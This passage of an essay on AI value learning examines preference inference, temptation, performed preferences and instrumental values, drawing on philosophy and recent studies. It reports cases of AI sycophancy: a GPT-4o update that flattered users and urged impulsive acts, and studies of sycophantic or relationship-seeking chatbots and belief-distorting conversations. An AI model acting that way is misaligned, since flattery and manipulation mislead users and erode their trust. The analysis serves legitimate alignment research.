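A company that sees only the number of items can't tell the last two rows apart. If it only makes its content more tempting, visits get longer until the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point, the thoughtful self expects to lose by opening the app, so it stops opening it and engagement drops to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in this case, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. They assume that the company is trying to make its users happy, so the problem comes entirely from reading behaviour as preference.

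In the model, more temptation can leave the user better off, up to a point, if more tempting items are also more valuable to the thoughtful self. To find that point, the company would need evidence besides the length of visits.

Users can also try to teach the algorithm what they would rather see. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses this as a game. Users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm towards the content they prefer in a limited number of steps. Short-sighted users engage fully with whatever tempts them and can end up with a lot of regret. The correction therefore depends on the user's foresight, which Ana lacks at eleven at night.

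Another option is to ask people while they scroll. *Compass* (2026) tested a feed that prompts users to reflect on what they are watching. Its users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than users of an ordinary feed did, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the thoughtful self's preferences are the user's "actual" ones. Their formulas would work equally well with the impulsive self in that role, so the choice between the two needs a separate argument.

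### What makes a desire genuine

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in the 1970s that people can have wants about their own wants. One of his examples is an addict who takes a drug while wishing the craving did not move him. The craving explains what he does, but he doesn't identify with it. By this test, Ana doesn't genuinely desire the late episode if she wishes she were less easily drawn in.

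The test works less well when the want about wants is the doubtful one. Suppose Ana's parents taught her that television is idle, and she is ashamed of enjoying it even on a free Sunday. She wishes she didn't want to watch it. An assistant that acted on this wish would take away a harmless pleasure because of a shame she might reject if she thought about it. Wants about wants can come from other people or from a passing mood, like any other wants, so it isn't obvious why they should take priority.

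Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, makes a different distinction, between two senses of wanting. People can want something in the sense that they are disposed to try to get it, or in the sense that it genuinely attracts them, meaning that they find it appealing and tend to view the prospect with pleasure. Heathwood argues that only wanting in the second sense matters to well-being. He uses Warren Quinn's case of a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off, and Derek Parfit's case of an addict who has a strong desire each morning for an injection that is neither pleasant nor painful, and whose supply never runs out. If every disposition to act counted, each injection would make the addict's life better, an odd conclusion that Heathwood avoids by counting only attraction.

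It is less clear that a value learner should go by attraction alone. Heathwood describes two friends who both secretly long for the last slice of pizza. One lets the other have it and never regrets it. She was attracted only to eating the slice, so on his account she acted against her own interest. That may be right about her well-being, but she also valued her friend having the slice. An assistant that served only her attractions would have overruled her decision to give it away.

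Attraction doesn't rule out temptation either. Heathwood's smoker craves cigarettes throughout the month in which he gives them up, so they attract him, while his wish to quit is cool and prudent. Ana is attracted to the next episode too. A theory based on attraction must also count how she will feel the next day to explain why the assistant should not play it. Heathwood also grants that attraction is harder to measure than behaviour, because people can choose things that don't attract them.

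A third test is whether a want would survive full information. This works well for mistakes, such as Ben's when he takes anchovies for tuna. It also helps with a variant of the smoker case in which he dies of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of his difficult month. If he had known, he might not have wanted to quit, and it seems right that quitting did him no good. But information does not remove compulsions. The man with the radios could know everything about them and still reach for the switch. Nor would the test rule out Ana's want, since she already knows that she will be tired tomorrow.

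Requiring calm reflection as well as information would probably exclude Ana's late episode, though it is often unclear what people would want after idealised reflection. An assistant can use these tests without settling which is right. It can find out whether Ana would like to be rid of the want, how much she enjoys what she wants, and whether she changes her mind when she learns something new. When the answers agree, the assistant has better evidence than any one of them would provide alone.

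### Immediate ratings and later regret

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

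Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests that decided releases measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, which it later called a mistake. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Users' approval in testing did not reveal the problem, though nobody can say how much of it came from the ratings, because several changes went in at once.

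Experiments also find that many people like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective AI at 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one at 4.47. These are first impressions, and people may feel differently after a month.

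In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 British adults talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks. They had adjusted some versions of the model to seek a relationship with the user and others to avoid one. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, people's sadness at the end of conversations grew, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of that growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

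Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking something and wanting it. For a value learner, this makes persistence a poor test of a genuine desire, because a person can keep wanting something, and even want it more, while enjoying it less. In this study, four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to people's psychological and social health.

If first ratings are unreliable, one remedy is to ask again later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their conversations with chatbots and then rate them again after an average of 44 hours, once a related email had arrived. People changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 of the 71 pairs of ratings, and lowered it in 32 of those 40. Of the five qualities rated, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and the group was very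 small, so this is weak evidence.

The reasons people gave are more informative. One participant, relying on a chatbot, confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy and then learned that it no longer applied. Her first rating was mistaken because she believed something false, not because she had been tempted, and her later rating was more accurate because she had found out. A delayed rating can correct for both temptation and false belief, but only if the person learns what went wrong.

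A much larger study suggests that people often don't. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the AI model Claude that could distort users' beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average.

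Ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the model had drafted. These users often expressed regret in the same conversation, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But ratings were above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Most of those users went on believing them, and because people only regret mistakes they have noticed, looking for regret would miss most of these cases.

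Sharma and colleagues could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so their study compares different people's ratings and does not show the same person approving at first and regretting it later. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and people who give ratings may be unusual.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes a way to get users' later judgments without waiting for them. After a user acts on a chatbot's advice, for example by buying something, a model simulates what happens next, such as whether the product does what the user needed. The user gives feedback only after seeing this simulated outcome. This training rewards a chatbot less for making a bad purchase sound good, provided the simulation is accurate. If the simulation reproduces a false belief that the user holds, the feedback will reflect that belief.

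### Is it paternalistic to call a want momentary?

Ana might ask why the assistant should listen to her in the morning and not at eleven at night. DesRoches discusses a version of this objection, by Infante and colleagues, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*. Joe chooses cake over fruit in a cafeteria and regrets it later in front of a mirror. Some economists would say he truly prefers the fruit, but Joe thinks small pleasures matter as well as health, and that there is a place in life for acting spontaneously. He is attending to the cake in the cafeteria and to his waistline at the mirror, and it isn't obvious that he reasons better in one place than in the other.

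The same objection applies to the figure of −3 for Ana's late episode. The figure includes the next day's tiredness at full weight, and nothing in her choices shows that this weighting is right. Her regret isn't neutral evidence either, because at seven in the morning she is tired and the pleasure is over. She may then give the pleasure too little weight, just as she gave the tiredness too little the night before.

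The objection is right that calling a want momentary is a value judgment. But an assistant can't avoid making one, because playing the next episode automatically favours Ana's preferences at eleven over those she has the day before. It can, however, rely on her own standards as far as possible when making that judgment.

DesRoches suggests judging Joe's choice by his own commitments. Suppose Joe is committed to his health, meaning that he cares about it in many different settings, approves of caring about it when he reflects, and thinks he has good reasons to. If he plans to eat well because of this commitment and then chooses the cake, he has failed by his own standards. DesRoches treats acting on such a commitment as evidence that Joe is better off, not as what being better off consists in. DesRoches also accepts that this approach won't settle every choice. If Joe has no such commitment,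 or is equally committed to spontaneity, the argument gives no reason to override his choice of cake.

How the assistant acts on its conclusion matters too. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering the user, even if it means well. Ana's assistant could stop playing episodes automatically and ask her instead. If it has misjudged her, she only has to press a button to keep watching. Locking the television at eleven would be much harder to justify, unless she had asked for it in advance to avoid temptation, as Beth does by taking the longer walk.

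Her answers would also give the assistant new evidence. She may be glad to have stayed up for the last episode of a series, or with a friend who was visiting. If she presses the button most nights and still says on a quiet Sunday afternoon that she is happy with the arrangement, the assistant was probably wrong to think the late episodes were only an impulse.

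## Choices and statements made for an audience

The assistant can ask Ana about her late episodes, but she knows it will act on her answers. So far it has treated her choices as if she made them with nobody watching. People often adjust their behaviour when they know someone is drawing conclusions from it. A choice or statement shaped by its audience in this way is a performed expression.

Ana may act more clearly than she normally would in order to teach the assistant something. If the assistant misses that she is teaching, it misjudges how much it can infer from each action. She may also want to look good, for instance by saving a documentary that she will never watch, which biases the assistant's estimate of her values towards whatever her audience approves of. Or she may conform, praising a restaurant because all her colleagues do. Conformity biases a whole group in the same direction,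 so collecting statements from more people doesn't average out the error.

### Doing a task and showing it

Suppose a teacher wants to convey the idea of even numbers with three examples. If the examples are drawn at random with repeats allowed, 2, 2, 2 is as likely as 2, 18, 202, but a pupil who sees the first set will probably think the idea is "the number 2". *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to inverse reinforcement learning. Someone doing a task acts to get reward, while someone showing it picks the behaviour from which an observer can best infer what the reward is.

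Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call these two people literal and pedagogic. If r is a reward function and d a demonstration, the definitions are:

Literal demonstrator: P(d given r) is proportional to exp(reward of d under r)

Literal learner: P(r given d) is proportional to the literal demonstrator's P(d given r)

Pedagogic demonstrator: P(d given r) is proportional to [the literal learner's P(r given d)]^α

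The learner initially treats every reward function as equally likely, and α sets how carefully the teacher chooses. A pedagogic learner applies Bayes' rule assuming that the demonstrator is pedagogic.

Ho and colleagues had people cross a grid of coloured tiles, where stepping on some colours lost them points. People who were only playing took efficient routes. Those who knew that a second person would learn from watching them wandered across several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the players. A standard algorithm recovered the rewards better from these demonstrations than from the players' routes, even though it assumes that the person is simply doing the task.

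### Ana shows the assistant a route

Ana can walk from the station to her office along a street or through a park, and the two routes are equally long. The assistant knows that she is happy on the street and thinks there is a 50% chance that she dislikes the park. If she dislikes it, she always takes the street. If she doesn't mind it and is just walking to work, she takes each route half the time. One morning she takes the street. A literal assistant concludes that the probability that she dislikes the park is 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3.

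Now suppose she is teaching, with α = 1, and doesn't mind the park. A literal assistant would be certain that she doesn't mind it if she walked through it, but would give this a probability of only 1/3 if she took the street. She therefore takes the park with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4, and the street with probability 1/4. If she takes the street, an assistant that assumes she is teaching gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 4/5, that she dislikes the park, compared with 2/3 for a literal assistant.

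That evening the assistant gives her directions to a restaurant on the far side of the park. The short cut is worth 3 to her if she doesn't mind the park and −1 if she dislikes it, and walking round is worth 0. The short cut is the better bet as long as the probability that she dislikes the park is below 3/4. So after a morning on the street, the literal assistant sends her through the park and the pedagogic one sends her round. Averaged over both of her possible attitudes, the results are:

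| | Ana is teaching | Ana is just walking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant assumes she is teaching | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| Assistant assumes she is just walking | 1 | 1 |

By assuming that she is teaching, the assistant gains 0.125 if she is and loses 0.25 if she isn't. The loss comes from mornings when she didn't mind the park and happened to take the street, and the assistant mistook that choice for a message.

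Milli and Dragan prove that when a person and a machine share the same payoff, a literal learner with a teacher does at least as well on any task as a pedagogic learner with someone who isn't teaching. By assumption, a person who teaches a literal learner does no worse than one who doesn't try to. The literal learner is also perfectly adapted to people who aren't teaching, so it can't do better with them by switching to the pedagogic reading.

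The theorem still allows a pedagogic learner to do best with real teachers. But when Milli and Dragan tested both learners on the behaviour of 60 people from the tile experiment, the literal learner was slightly more accurate even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people teach unevenly. The pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of the teaching group, while the literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the other group. Uneven teaching can't be the whole explanation, because in a simulated population with the same mixture the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell only to 90 per cent, which would still have put it ahead.

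A more accurate model of how people teach would not necessarily help a learner infer their motives. Milli and Dragan give an example with nine observations that are four times as probable under one model as under another. Yet the joint probability of the true motives behind them is 0.125 under the first model and 0.148 under the second. The first model fits the observations better because it better predicts how often people take an action that reveals their motive under either model. It is worse at interpreting the ambiguous action, which is the one a learner needs help with.

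### Teaching a machine to be fair

Both models assume that teachers demonstrate the reward they pursue, but people may teach a machine to behave differently from how they normally behave. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Some participants knew that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these people changed their choices to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. Rejecting unfair offers cost them money, though the sums were small ($1 to $6, according to WashU Arts & Sciences).

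In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) investigated whether people training an AI reject unfair offers deliberately. Participants in the three experiments rejected such offers even though accepting them would have earned them more, both immediately and later. The researchers interpret this as a sign of intuition, but some participants could have rejected the offers deliberately because they cared more about fairness than about a few dollars.

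If the assistant learned from choices like these, it would overestimate how much money people give up for fairness when they aren't training anything. It might still learn correctly how they want a machine to divide money.

### Looking good and going along

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference because of social pressure. In his definition, a private preference is what the person "would express in the absence of social pressures" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, summarises the theory with a scale from 0 to 100. In his example, a person wants the outcome to be 30 and would find it satisfying to say so, but other people would react best to 70. The person will usually declare a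 number in between.

Suppose Ana's employer asks staff how strongly they favour returning to the office. Her own view is 30, her managers approve of 70, and she gives each equal weight, so she says 50. The assistant can't distinguish her from a colleague who really thinks 50. Among friends who approve of 10, though, she says 20. Her statements differ by 30 while the approved answers differ by 60, so the audience's view must get half the weight in what she says, and her own view must be 30. To work this out, the assistant has to know what each audience approves of, and the calculation fails if Ana cares more about her managers' opinion than her friends'.

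Pressure can also make public opinion change suddenly while private opinion stays the same. In Rasmusen's example, someone whose own ideal is 20 publicly supports 0 when everyone else supports 59, but switches to 100 when everyone else supports 60. Each person who switches raises the average, which may lead others to switch too. A system that learned its values from statements made before such a shift could be badly wrong about what people say afterwards, and may have been wrong from the start about what they wanted.

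Agreeing with a group isn't always falsification. In Solomon Asch's experiment, participants had to say which lines were the same length. When the experimenter's confederates had already given an obviously wrong answer, 32 per cent repeated it. Some people in that position may want to fit in, while others may doubt their own eyes. Rasmusen makes a similar point about a group that lets one person order at a Korean restaurant. The others may trust that person's judgment and so want to go along.

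A value learner can add to the pressure to conform. According to the model in *Acceptable Discourse*, people conform in the opinions they express because others read those opinions as signals of their values. A machine that infers values from opinions does the same, so people who care what it concludes have a reason to express opinions that reflect well on them.

It is hard to say how much having an audience distorts the evidence. Huang and colleagues measured a gap between people's stated values and their choices, but weakness of will, habit or a poor questionnaire can produce such a gap without an audience. *Measuring social desirability bias in a multi-ethnic cohort sample*, a study in Singapore, found that a tendency to give socially approved answers explained only a small part of the variation in what people reported about their exercise and diet, even in face-to-face interviews. Diet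 and exercise are fairly safe subjects, though, and people may hide more when they could lose a friend or a job by answering honestly.

### What raters and chatbot users perform

Someone paid to rate a chatbot's answers must give a score even when there is little to judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who gave the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a standard greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper cites survey research showing that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A score given for those reasons is meant for an audience and doesn't reflect a preference about the answer.

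Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating questions, perhaps in different words, and trusting consistent answers more. This would catch the rater with the greeting, but not someone who gives the approved answer every time. In one set of harm ratings, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, usually to a stricter one. The consistent raters may have had firmer views about harm or known which answer the researchers would approve of, and researchers can't tell which by repeating the questions.

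Raters who think their scores will be averaged also have a reason to exaggerate. If Ana would like slightly fewer crime dramas, she may give one the lowest possible score to make sure her score has an effect. Rasmusen observes that people who hope to influence a group's decision may overstate or hide how extreme their views are.

People's messages to an assistant can also misrepresent their values. Ana might ask the assistant to play an unreasonable landlord so that she can practise an argument, and then write things she would never say to her real landlord. She might ask for help with something shocking just to see whether the assistant refuses, and be pleased when it does. Taken literally, the first conversation suggests that she is rude and the second that she wanted the help. The assistant needs to work out why she wrote these messages, and if it can't, it should give them little weight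 as evidence of her values.

Language models can also distort the evidence when they interpret it. *PACIFIC (2026)* tested whether a model could identify personality traits. The model was right 85.69 per cent of the time when it judged abstract answer choices, but only 54.50 per cent when it judged users from the preferences they stated. It recognised every high score on a trait but only between 0 and 40 per cent of the low ones, such as a liking for routine over new experiences. The paper's explanation is that training on human ratings taught the model to treat low scores as faults and avoid attributing them to users. If so, an assistant might recommend an adventurous lunch even after Ana has told it frankly that she likes to eat the same one every day.

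Replacing human raters with models doesn't guarantee more honest ratings. *Two Wrongs, No Right (2026)* examines models that label text for social scientists, in tasks such as identifying hate speech. It describes recurring patterns of leniency, overcorrection and neutrality, and notes that a model can have acceptable average accuracy while using a socially sensitive label far too often or too rarely.

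### A lie detector for values

People can sometimes tell from a grimace or a hesitation that someone is faking a value. In *Using lying to detect human values*, Stuart Armstrong finds this puzzling because behaviour alone doesn't determine what anyone values. His explanation is that people have a model of their own values and use it to interpret others. Their own values therefore feel like facts to them, so lying about a value produces the same signs as lying about a fact.

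Armstrong proposes that developers train an AI to detect lies about factual matters, where they can check the truth, and then run it on a large collection of statements about morals and preferences. Statements it does not flag as lies would serve as evidence of what people value. The method depends on the normative assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this assumption, and their results count against it. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, they trained two small models on true and invented accounts of people's memories and plans, then tested them on sincere and faked opinions about subjects such as abortion. The models were right 53.12 and 49.40 per cent of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers trained them on opinions instead, accuracy rose to 80.64 and 82.60 per cent.

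True memories and plans contained more concrete language than invented ones, but faked opinions were more concrete than sincere ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that sincere people were weighing abstract considerations, while those faking an opinion found abstraction difficult. A detector that had learned to treat concrete language as a sign of truth would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about opinions.

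The models were small and old, so a current model might transfer better. But the first step of the proposal is doubtful as well. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger asked people to argue for claims they did or didn't believe, such as that camels store water in their humps. Detectors that had done well on older collections of lies performed close to chance on these texts. Large language models, including the larger ones, labelled most of the arguments truthful.

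Armstrong also has faces and voices in mind, which written text leaves out. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*, people detected lies with 52 per cent accuracy when they could only see the speaker and 63 per cent when they could only hear the speaker. Hesitation is an unreliable sign of lying. *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* reports that some studies found more "um" and "uh" in lies, others found fewer, and others found no reliable difference.

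Asking for reasons may work better. Mann, Vrij and colleagues (2023), in *All mouth and trousers?*, interviewed 110 people about which protest actions they considered acceptable, after instructing half of them to claim a much milder view than their own. The honest half gave more arguments for their stated view, and their answers sounded more plausible, immediate and clear. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, honest people did no worse than liars when arguing against their stated view. Ana's assistant could ask why she wants something, though a person with a strong motive to impress it could prepare an answer.

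### Sincere mistakes and values that grow from a performance

Even a perfect lie detector would not flag a person who is sincerely wrong. A reader's comment on Armstrong's proposal describes people who truly believe they are kind and love animals, and overlook their own behaviour when it shows otherwise. Suppose Ana sincerely says that staying close to her brother matters a great deal to her, but she hasn't called him for a year and finds excuses when he calls. The detector would find no lie, whether she holds the value and fails to act on it or only likes to think of herself as a devoted sister.

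Armstrong has a partial reply, because he thinks people's models of themselves define their values. On this view, Ana's sincere statement reports a value that her picture of herself helps to create. But her self-model can also contain false beliefs about her behaviour. The assistant could gently point out that she hasn't called and see whether she makes plans to, or decides that the relationship matters less to her than she thought.

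Acting for an audience can also change how people later behave or what they believe. Treiman and colleagues invited people back to the ultimatum game and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour, and the researchers conclude that it had become a habit. Velutharambath and colleagues worried that people who argued for a view in their experiments might come to believe it, so in later versions they recorded beliefs before and after the writing.

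A desire that began as a performance can become genuine, provided the person would stand by it on reflection. Suppose Ana starts buying fair-trade coffee to impress a new colleague. A year later the colleague has left, but she still buys it and is annoyed when the shop runs out. A detector would have classified her early statements as insincere, perhaps rightly, but that classification is now out of date. However, she may be buying the coffee out of habit, without caring where it comes from. The assistant can test this by offering a cheaper coffee and explaining the difference.

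### When a public statement is the better evidence

A person's public preference, in Kuran's sense, sometimes deserves more weight than their private one. Suppose Ana tells her running club that she will enter a race in the spring, partly because she knows they will ask about it. Most evenings, when she is alone, she prefers to stay on the sofa. She chose this audience to help her keep to a plan she had thought about, so her announcement may reflect her values better than her impulse to stay at home. An assistant that discounted everything she said in public would follow the impulse instead.

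A similar argument applies to the ultimatum game. A person who needs money may accept a low offer in private and still believe that nobody should make such offers. For a machine that will divide money among many people, what that person tries to teach it is arguably more relevant than the offers they would accept. Rejecting an offer also costs the person real money, which makes it stronger evidence than a free statement in favour of fairness.

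The assistant learns more from a statement that goes against the audience's preference. If Ana tells managers who approve of 70 that her view is 30, the pressure can't explain her answer, and on the simple averaging model her private view must be 30 or lower. If she says 70, she may be sincere, but the assistant learns much less from her answer. Most public statements, like her promise to the running club, please the audience at least a little. If she also trains on wet mornings when nobody from the club will know, the assistant has good reason to think she wants to run the race. If she runs only on club nights, she may mainly want the company.

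## Predicting unseen values from known ones

Suppose the assistant has concluded that Ana really wants to run the spring race. It can then guess that she would hate to sprain an ankle in March, because a sprain would stop her from running, even though she has never sprained one or mentioned the possibility. A system could use inferences like this to extend a few known values to many outcomes for which it has no direct evidence.

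### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

De Font-Reaulx argues that human values are connected because people often want one thing in the belief that it will help bring about something else they want. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, shares his wish for a bedroom without scorpions, because he assumes that the cousin wants to stay healthy. Philosophers call values held for the sake of something else instrumental, and those held for no further reason intrinsic. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain.

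His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Someone who knows that she wants to avoid flu and thinks the vaccine works can predict that she will want it. Someone who only sees her getting the vaccine can reason in the other direction, and infer that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the value of an outcome o that affects other outcomes x₁ to xₙ:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

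Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x given o) + V(not x)P(not x given o)] − [V(x)P(x given not o) + V(not x)P(not x given not o)]

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, and P is the person's own probabilities, which may be inaccurate. The impact is how much o changes the expected value of x, according to the person's model of the world.

Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She believes that vaccination lowers her chance of flu from 0.15 to 0.05. Her expected value from flu is then −5 with the vaccine and −15 without it, so the vaccine's impact is 10. She dislikes the needle, so r is −1, and vaccination is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to her. If she were already immune, the vaccine would not change her chance of flu and would be worth −1.

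The probabilities have to describe what vaccination causes. If doctors offer the vaccine mainly to people with weak lungs, being vaccinated is a sign that someone is likely to catch flu, and the formula would make the vaccine look harmful. De Font-Reaulx avoids this by imagining a change in whether Miriam is vaccinated while everything that led up to it stays the same.

### A vaccine for a disease nobody has met

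Now suppose a new virus appears. Scientists expect it to cause a week of fever much like flu, and expect 1 in 50 people who catch it to lose their sense of smell permanently. Miriam has never thought about this virus, but the assistant knows that a week like that is worth −100 to her. It also knows that she loves cooking, so it estimates that losing her sense of smell would be worth −1,000. Catching the virus is then worth −100 − 0.02 × 1,000, or −120.

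If she believes a new vaccine would lower her risk from 0.3 to 0.1, its protection is worth 0.2 × 120 = 24. Subtracting 1 for the needle and 5 for a day of tiredness afterwards leaves 18. The assistant can predict that she will want the vaccine without any record of how she, or anyone else, has responded to the virus. De Font-Reaulx hopes a machine could predict people's attitudes to unprecedented catastrophes in the same way, from the damage these would do to things people already care about.

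A plain utility function, which gives each outcome a number but no reason, isn't enough to make this prediction. Suppose Omar has the same utilities as Miriam for flu vaccination (9) and flu (−100), but thinks vaccines don't work. He gets vaccinated because his employer pays a bonus worth 10 to him. Without a bonus, he would value the new vaccine at −6, because he expects only the needle and the tiredness from it.

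Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives a legal example of the same weakness. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the air above their land, with no upper limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed reasonable because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A learner with data only on landowners' preference for unlimited control could not have estimated what they would lose.

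Standard decision theory keeps utilities and probabilities separate, so a learner with a utility for illness and a separate model of Miriam's beliefs could do the whole calculation above. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning already has the tools for this. The criticism applies instead to a learner that sees Miriam choose the vaccine and attaches the reward to being vaccinated, because that learner has no reason to expect her to want other protection against flu.

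### Predicting from similar people

Spotify predicts what someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners, without using anyone's reasons. This suits music, where people often can't explain their preferences. If 1,000 listeners share Ana's taste in twelve bands and 800 of them like a thirteenth, the service can estimate an 80 per cent chance that she will like it too. De Font-Reaulx also mentions a proposal by Earp and colleagues to predict the preferences of patients who are too ill to express them.

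Psychologists also usually describe the links between values as correlations. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) compares language models with people by checking whether ten basic values correlate in the same pattern in both. But a correlation doesn't show whether people want one thing as a means to another. People who buy cough syrup also tend to buy tissues, because both help with colds. If a new treatment ended a customer's colds, she would want neither, but a shop that relied on the correlation would keep recommending tissues because she once bought the syrup.

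The new virus has no precedents, but this method could still help with part of the calculation. Many people have lost their sense of smell, and their experience is evidence of how much Miriam would mind losing hers.

### Learning what people see as similar

A system can also predict a new value from the known values of similar things, if it judges similarity as people do. Suppose it knows that Ana rates stealing sweets at 10 out of 100 and tipping a cashier at 90, and it has to predict how she would rate keeping extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake. If it weights stealing at 0.8 and tipping at 0.2, it predicts 26. If it mainly considers which descriptions mention a cashier, it might reverse the weights and predict 74.

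*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested this idea on 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People in the United States rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and enjoyability, and judged how similar pairs of actions were. The researchers also collected similarity judgments from 16 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and from four GPT models.

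They then gave a simple learning program one model's similarity judgments, which the program could not change. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions from a set of 25 and received a slightly noisy version of that action's human rating as its reward. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

Programs chose more moral unseen actions when their similarity judgments were closer to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Correctly judging how similar new actions were to familiar ones mattered most, as the paper's mathematical analysis had predicted. For eight of the other nine qualities, the correlations were between 0.23 and 0.61. The exception was difficulty, for which human-like judgments gave no reliable benefit on unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on a person's own abilities. That could be a problem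 for Ana's assistant, since many of her values may be just as personal, and the experiment used ratings averaged over 20 people.

Human-like similarity helped on some tasks but not all. When the reward was the number of characters in a description, a program that compared descriptions by length did better during learning than one that used human judgments. With morality as the reward, the program that used human judgments earned an average of 80, compared with 44 for the one that compared lengths. When nine chat models chose actions directly, the correlation between human-like similarity and reward was only 0.10, probably because most of them almost never chose an immoral action.

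Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so similarity may not be enough to predict unseen values. If Ana walks round a building because she doesn't think of its lobby as a public passage, an assistant that sees the lobby as a short cut may conclude that she enjoys the longer walk. The paper proposes inferring a person's concepts and values together.

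Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) later studied what makes a model's concepts human-like in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked 77 models which of two objects was more similar to a third, using a set of 128 that included a lion and a banjo. Models trained to follow instructions organised these concepts more as people do, while the number of parameters had little influence. They did not test whether these models were also better at learning values.

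In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' behaviour on 66 values. To predict the changes, they represented each value by the difference in a model's internal activity between responses that supported it and responses that opposed it. The similarity of these representations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured changes, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of the values' written descriptions. So the way a model applies a value seems to reveal more about its links to other values than the value's description does. These results don't establish whether the same links exist between people's values.

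### Finding the intrinsic values

A learner can use De Font-Reaulx's formula to calculate instrumental values from intrinsic ones, but it still has to find the intrinsic ones. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a woman chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

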